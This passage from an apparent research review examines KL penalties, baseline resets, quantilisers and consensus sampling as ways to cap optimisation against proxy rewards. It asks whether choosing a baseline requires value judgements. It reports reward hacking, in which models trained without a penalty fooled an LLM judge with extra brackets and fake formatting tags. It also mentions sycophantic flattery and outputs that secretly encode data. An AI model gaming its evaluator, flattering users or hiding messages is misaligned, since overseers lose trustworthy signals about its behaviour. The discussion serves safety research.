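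Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting does more than weaken the penalty. They trained a small Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward. One run used a penalty of 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and another used a fixed penalty of 0.06. By step 1,200, when the theory predicts the two should match, their proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

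They repeated the comparison with four models, tuning the strength of the penalty, and measured how often the larger reward model rated each model's summaries above reference summaries. Resets raised this win rate from 62% to 78% for the smallest Pythia model, from 69% to 76% for a larger one, and from 54% to 70% for a small Qwen model. A larger Qwen model stayed at about 82%. Keeping the original baseline and weakening the penalty in stages also helped, but less.

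In their explanation, the proxy reward rises quickly soon after each reset and then levels off. If training continues, the model settles where small changes to its parameters make little difference to the reward. The proxy's errors are often narrow peaks, so the proxy tends to be more accurate in these flat regions. In one run, the steepness and the proxy's errors did fall together towards the end of each stage.

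Resets don't always have an advantage. On a second task, following general instructions, they did no better overall than an ordinary penalty, and clearly worse for the largest model. GPT-4.1 Nano rated the reset models' answers above reference answers 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of the time for three sizes of Qwen, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the models trained with the penalty.

Penalising steepness directly, without any KL penalty, did best on that task, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. This method can reduce exploitation of the proxy without measuring how far the model has moved from a baseline, but it doesn't limit how strongly the model selects for a high score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could steer a model towards a wrong answer if the proxy overrates a broad, flat region.

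### Why resets help training

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues gave another reason why resets work. They show that training with a fixed baseline can fail badly even when the original model already gives the best response reasonably often. In their example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. The average reward rises steadily during training, but the best response almost disappears. Training then needs an exponentially large number of steps to recover, although sampling a few responses from the original model would have found the best one.

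A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this. The model can get close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty also lets the best response disappear. Resets allow a strong penalty at every stage, which keeps each step small and easy to learn. If every stage reaches its ideal solution, the best response never becomes less likely than it was in the original model. After *t* stages, the average reward is at most β × ln *C* / *t* below the maximum, where *C* is the average number of tries the original model needs to find a best response. With β = 1 and *C* = 6, the shortfall after 100 stages is at most 0.018.

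This is useful to a developer whose reward is correct, but "best" here means best according to the reward used in training. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem shows that enough resets take the model as close as you like to the proxy's maximum, which is what an optimisation cap is supposed to prevent. The strong penalty at each stage makes the optimisation easier but doesn't reduce its total amount. The full guarantees cover simplified models that give a single response to each prompt, so they may not hold exactly for agents that use tools over many steps.

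### Whether current training keeps the penalty

Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models at the time of their paper as trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Published recipes for training models to reason are more mixed. The table combines what Ackermann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report about six of these recipes.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Baseline |
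|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Left out | None |
| Olmo 3 | Left out | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Left out | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept | Reset periodically |
| ProRL | Kept | Reset periodically |
| Kimi K2 | Built into the training objective | Latest version of the model |

None of the six keeps the model close to its original version throughout. This suggests that a fixed baseline is no longer the norm for this kind of training, though all six date from 2025 and may not represent the leading closed models of late 2026.

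Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues on school mathematics problems show why developers might drop the penalty. When a program checked the answers, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 72.9% of test problems without a penalty and 72.4% with one. A smaller Qwen model solved 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it, though the researchers hadn't tuned the penalty's strength for this task. The penalty mattered much more when another language model judged the answers. Training without it lowered the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it raised accuracy to 55.5%. The models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with tricks such as extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

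Without the penalty, clipping can still limit training, and many recipes use it. Clipping stops rewarding an update once it has changed a response's probability by more than a set ratio. That change is measured against the version of the model that wrote the latest batch of responses, so the baseline for clipping also moves, in this case with every batch. Huang and colleagues treat clipping as a complement to the penalty, not a substitute for it.

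Developers who want the benefits of resets can still keep a copy of the original model and measure the total divergence from it after each stage, as Ackermann and colleagues did in their summarisation experiments. For the assistant that reviews business plans, this check would show 1.61 bits after the fourth stage, when the penalty in training registers only 0.04.

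## Whether choosing a baseline is a value judgement

A developer who limits how far a model moves from its original version is relying on the original to be reasonably safe. If the original flattered people, staying close to it preserves the flattery. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the baseline is good enough. The limit was attractive because designers can't write down everything they want, and this decision may bring back the same problem.

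### The specification problem returns

The argument has four steps:

1. A cap limits a system's harm only in comparison with the baseline's harm.
2. A cap therefore keeps a system safe only if the baseline does little harm, so whoever approves a baseline has to judge how harmful it is.
3. The harm in question is whatever the proxy leaves out, since a system that pursues the proxy already tends to avoid the harms that the proxy counts.
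4. To approve a baseline, then, designers have to judge the same things that they couldn't write into the proxy, and the problem of specifying what they want returns.

The quantiliser's guarantee fits the first step well, since it limits expected hidden cost to 1/*q* times the baseline's. A KL budget instead limits how far expected harm can rise above the baseline's, so both limits depend on how harmful the baseline is. Suppose a judge gives every response a harm score from 0 to 1. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that a budget of κ nats keeps the average score within √(κ/2) of the baseline's. If the baseline's average is 0.01 and the budget is 0.02 nats, the trained model's average is at most 0.11. With a budget of 2 nats or more, the formula allows any average score from 0 to 1.

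*Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, explains that keeping a model close to its original behaviour does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions or excessive force. Such a guarantee would need further assumptions, including one about which states are safe.

Carey builds the second step into the definition of the problem. Demonstrations are "*k*-adequate" if their expected hidden cost is at most *k*. On this view, designers may leave something out of the proxy as long as the people demonstrating the task get it right. But the quantiliser's guarantee depends on *k*, which someone has to estimate.

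Estimating *k* requires judging how bad each accident is, as well as counting accidents, because *k* is in the same units as the proxy. Suppose the hospital's proxy gives one point for each patient who leaves the waiting list. The designers then have to decide how many points to deduct for frightening a patient into giving up an appointment. Even if they only want to limit harm, without comparing it with the proxy score, they have to weigh a frightened patient against a cancelled operation.

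The same objection applies to other ways of restraining a system. *Correlated Proxies* argues that adding hard constraints only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

### Values in the description and the null action

Designers can also bring in values before they assign any probabilities, when they decide which features of actions to record. Suppose the hospital's AI phones patients to offer them cancelled appointments, and a monitor records how many people it phones but not where they live. The AI could start phoning only people in the richest district, and the measured divergence would stay at zero. The designers will record the district if they think fairness between districts matters. They probably won't record whether a patient's surname has an even number of letters, although that would be just as easy. Recording everything isn't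 a neutral alternative, because trivial details can then account for most of the divergence.

Choosing a null action can require a value judgement. Suppose a government uses an AI to pay housing benefit, and the AI stops paying a family. If the null action is to send no money, stopping the payments matches the baseline and doesn't count towards a cap. It does depart from the baseline if the null action is to repeat last month's payments. Which null action is better depends partly on whether the family is entitled to the money, and a forecast of what would have happened can't determine that.

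### A proof and a disaster

Some very improbable results are very good, as an example from mathematics shows, so a cap on extreme actions can exclude something valuable. If extreme actions were nearly always bad, a cap would exclude little of value. Nobody would then have to look closely at what it excluded, and designers could perhaps avoid these judgements.

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator keeps at least one line within itself. Quantum physics uses Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on such a space also keeps some closed subspace within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

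*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces the history of the invariant subspace problem. Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one class of operators, and Lomonosov extended this to a larger class in 1973. In the 1980s Enflo and Read showed that the answer is no in some more general spaces. Gallardo and Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes for Hilbert spaces, but a gap in the proof came to light within days and they withdrew their paper. Enflo also announced a yes for Hilbert spaces in 2023.

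The answer is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports rebuilding the formal version of the proof and running it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not only the more general spaces where mathematicians already knew the answer.

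Finding the counterexample is very improbable under a baseline of human mathematicians' behaviour. Suppose 200 specialists had each worked on the problem for 50 years without finding one. After those 10,000 years of work, the chance of finding one in another year's work is probably below 3 in 10,000, so finding one scores at least 11.7 bits. If we instead count the exact text as the action, its five pages contain perhaps 15,000 characters, and a policy of always writing them has a divergence of about 15,000 bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. A policy of always writing some other five pages, even five pages of mistakes, has about the same divergence.

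Another of Claude's results shows how a similar discovery could have been harmful. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that Claude discovered for problems related to two new encryption standards. At the sizes used in practice, the algorithm is much slower than known attacks, so the standards remain secure. If it had been fast, publishing it could have exposed a great deal of private data to anyone with a large enough quantum computer.

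If a practical attack and the proof had the same baseline probability, no KL budget could allow the proof and forbid the attack. The divergence stays the same if we swap a policy's probabilities for two actions that are equally likely under the baseline, so a policy that always publishes the attack is exactly as far from the baseline as one that always publishes the proof. A limit on the largest rise in probability has the same problem.

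Bits of optimisation also depend on the proxy's ranking, but this doesn't help. If the proxy ranks the proof higher, the proof scores at least as many bits as the attack, so any cap that allows the proof also allows the attack. A cap can block the attack while allowing the proof only if the proxy ranks the attack higher, and then the designers are relying on the cap to correct a bad proxy in this one case.

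The designers could instead let the AI submit only formal proofs and use a proof checker to reject the invalid ones. This would distinguish Claude's counterexample from the failed proof of 2013. However, the checker would not test whether a theorem is safe to publish, and Anthropic published a formal version of the main claims about the encryption problems too. Somebody would still have to decide which theorems to ask for.

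MIRI describes a related idea of Taylor's, targeted-impact quantilisation, in which the system must have a low impact only within a specified domain. If designers included power stations and hospitals in that domain but left out mathematics, they would be judging that mathematics is harmless, and research on encryption is an obvious exception.

Changing the baseline might also allow the proof. Nine days before the internal model found the proof, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a related question. The proof would be less improbable under a baseline of specialists who had just read that construction. But nobody would have thought of this baseline without knowing which result they wanted to allow.

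### Trusting the baseline to avoid catastrophes

One reply to the argument is that a baseline only has to avoid the particular catastrophes that worry the designers, and doesn't have to be good in every other way. Cohen and colleagues require only this of the trusted people whom their system imitates. A cautious pension-fund manager may be dull, slow and mistaken about the economy, and still be very unlikely to crash the market.

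*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) collects training data with a policy that stays within a designated set of safe states. It then trains a second policy for high reward, with a KL penalty that discourages actions the first policy was unlikely to take. The first policy can be bad at the task as long as it stays within the safe set.

People's behaviour is also likely to contain information that their instructions leave out. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, compares the designer to a teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. For example, nobody tells a new receptionist not to delete the waiting list, but all the other receptionists follow that rule.

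Designers can probably choose a baseline without a complete account of what is good, because people who disagree about most political questions can still agree that an epidemic or a market crash would be a disaster. The designers still have to specify which outcomes count as catastrophes, or which states are safe, but this is fairly easy for some systems. For example, a factory could require a robot arm never to press on a person with more than a certain force.

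This reply is weaker when the harm is part of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the hospital's receptionists give cancelled appointments to whoever phones most often, which is bad for people who are too ill to phone. The staff don't regard this as a mistake, so they don't avoid it, and nobody mentions it in the proxy. If 5% of appointments are allocated this way under the baseline, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could raise that to 50% without causing a catastrophe or violating its guarantee.

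The forum post lists other conditions a task must meet. A modest improvement on human performance has to be enough, people have to put everything important into either the proxy or their demonstrations, and the system must not make rare but enormously beneficial actions less common. The post leaves open whether any important task meets all of them. The last condition is difficult for a system that does mathematics, since the baseline's most valuable actions might be discoveries that the proxy does not score highly.

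### A record of safe behaviour

A developer could choose a baseline because it has a long record of safe behaviour. Passengers likewise don't need a theory of value to prefer an airline that has gone thirty years without a crash. This reply challenges the argument's final step, from judging harm to specifying it. People can often tell that something has gone wrong without being able to write a rule that covers every case. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relies on this ability, since people only have to say which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer.

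A record, though, contains only what somebody thought to count. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, for example, it counted users' approval and missed the model's flattery. Some harms also take a long time to appear. Builders used asbestos for decades before the cancers it causes became widely known, so its early record would have looked good. The record of human behaviour as a whole has an even larger gap, because it can't include any disaster that would have left nobody alive to record it.

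A baseline's record may also come from conditions that no longer hold. The models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* were trained with a guardrail in place, and the KL penalty compared them with the baseline only under that guardrail. The limit on harm therefore doesn't carry over to plain chat without the guardrail. An engineer who relies on a record has to judge which differences between the old and new conditions could matter.

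Airlines, hospitals and power stations still learn a lot from their records, and people seldom disagree about whether a plane has crashed. With a record, designers need less theory, but they still have to decide which events to count as harm. For rare disasters, such as a market crash caused by the fund managers, they also need a lot of data.

### Combining several baselines

If designers don't know which baseline to trust, they could use several and allow only what is reasonably ordinary under all of them. The pessimistic imitator does something similar with its explanations of one person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a version for any models whose response probabilities we can calculate. The paper focuses especially on dangers that no inspection can find, such as a picture that secretly encodes a credit card number or a program with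 a well-hidden security flaw.

Suppose there are three models, and the designers think that at least two of them are safe but don't know which. The method has these steps:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write a response.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the three models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.
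4. If the response is rejected, start again. After *R* rounds without an acceptance, give no answer.

Here are two possible responses to a request for a letter. Real letters would have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 4% | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| Letter with a hidden message | 0.01% | 0.01% | 30% | 0.1% |

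Model C is far more likely than the others to write the second letter, so the method nearly always rejects it, even if the letter looks innocent. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe response is at most *R* times the average for the two safest models. If each of those two gives an unsafe response once in a million, and *R* is 10, the combined system gives one at most once in 100,000, however bad the third model is.

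The proof covers every set of unsafe responses, so nobody has to define safety to run the method. This seems to seriously challenge the argument about values. But the guarantee is useful only if at least two of the three models seldom do harm. If all three are unsafe in the same way, as they might be after training on similar data, they will agree on unsafe responses. The designers therefore have to judge the models as a group, which is easier than certifying any one of them but still requires some idea of what harm is.

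The proof also counts giving no answer as safe. That is reasonable for a request to write a letter, but not for a system that decides when a patient with diabetes needs insulin, where choosing silence as the null action could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues point out that the method doesn't cover harm to society or harm that builds up over many interactions.

The main drawback is reduced usefulness. The chance that a round produces an accepted response depends on how much the models overlap. If that chance is 20%, ten rounds all fail about 11% of the time, but if it is 0.1%, they all fail 99% of the time. Even harmless language models may overlap very little, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. Requiring a response to be ordinary under all three models would mean using only the lowest of the three probabilities, so a single bad model could block every response.

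The method would probably not output Claude's counterexample. If two models wrote only what human specialists might try, and a third found the new construction, the method would almost always give no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They compare such a model to Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that became an official US standard. It had seemed the best-designed option, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate back door for the National Security Agency. A proof checker can verify a proof of a theorem, but most improbable proposals have no comparable test.

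### The baseline that comes with the proxy

Another reply is that designers have usually chosen a baseline, without noticing, by the time they have chosen a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* argues that people who write a proxy usually "imagine a distribution of behavior" and look for a measure that works well under it. Average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. The designer who chose it was assuming normal driving and did not consider cars that stop for ever on a slip road.

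The paper defines a measure as a correlated proxy, relative to a baseline policy, if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the baseline gets. This solves two problems with earlier definitions by excluding measures that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and by specifying how bad a result must be to count as hacking. A stricter definition called a proxy unhackable only if optimising it could never do harm, which turned out to require a proxy equivalent to the true reward.

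A simplified version of the traffic example shows how the baseline enters:

| | Average speed (proxy) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | 2 | 2 |
| Traffic is busy | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic is jammed | 0 | 0 |
| A stopped car blocks the slip road | 3 | −5 |

If human driving produces the first three situations equally often and never the fourth, the correlation between speed and true value is 1, so speed is a perfect proxy. If all four were equally common, the correlation would be about −0.58, and speed would not count as a proxy. Someone who proposes speed as a proxy must therefore be assuming something like the first baseline.

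This reply shows that a baseline need not be arbitrary. Once designers have chosen a proxy, it is a matter of fact which situations they had in mind, and we can often find out by asking them. They already made most of the value judgement when they decided that speed was a good enough sign of what drivers care about.

But the proxy doesn't determine a single baseline. In the example, speed is also a perfect proxy under a smoother baseline in which traffic flows freely 90% of the time and is busy the other 10%. Suppose an AI keeps traffic flowing freely 90% of the time and blocks the slip road the other 10%, for an average true value of 1.3. That is better than the original baseline, which averages 1, but worse than the smoother one, which averages 1.9, so the AI is hacking its reward only relative to the smoother baseline. Whether its driving counts as a failure therefore depends on a judgement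 about how well people ought to drive.

The definition also refers to the true reward, which the designers couldn't write down. They estimate the correlation from a sample of behaviour, and if they misjudge that sample because they forget about the people waiting on the slip road, the estimate will be wrong as well.

### How much judgement a baseline needs

People who call the choice of a baseline a value judgement may be making any of three claims. The mildest is that the choice requires some judgement about what is good or bad. A stronger claim is that it requires as many such judgements as writing down the whole goal. The strongest is that no baseline is better than any other.

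The arguments support the mildest claim. Each reply reduces the number of judgements, but designers still have to list some catastrophes, decide what to record as an accident, choose which models to combine or assess a sample of driving. Even someone who only wants to limit a system's selectivity, not prevent harm, has to decide which differences between actions to record. If the cap is meant for safety, at least some of these decisions depend on what people care about.

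The second claim is much less plausible, because avoiding disaster often takes far less information than describing everything good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a simplified example in which the information needed about the true reward grows with the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome. If only one of 1,000 outcomes is safe, identifying it takes about 10 bits, while ranking all 1,000 from best to worst takes about 8,500.

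Experiments also suggest this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a bad proxy could be repaired with far fewer preference comparisons than learning a reward from scratch requires, since correcting the reward for a few kinds of event may be enough. The preferences were simulated, so real people's answers might be less consistent. Still, a rough proxy and a mediocre reference policy together already contained most of the information needed.

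The argument does not support the third claim. If the cautious managers cause fewer crashes than the daring traders and are no worse in any other way, they are the better baseline for anyone who dislikes crashes. The choice becomes controversial when each baseline is better in some respect. If the managers also earn less for pensioners, designers have to decide how much extra income would justify a slightly higher risk of a crash, which is the kind of question they would face in writing the goal.

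The designers also need more judgement when the cap is looser. A quantiliser with *q* = ½ at most doubles the baseline's expected hidden cost, so a rough opinion that the baseline is fairly harmless may be enough. With *q* = 1/2^20, everything the system does could be behaviour that the baseline shows only about once in a million times. The designers would then have to know which of those rare actions are harmful, including ones that nobody has seen. A cap loose enough to permit a discovery like Claude's counterexample therefore requires much more careful judgement about harm than one that only lets an assistant write slightly better letters.
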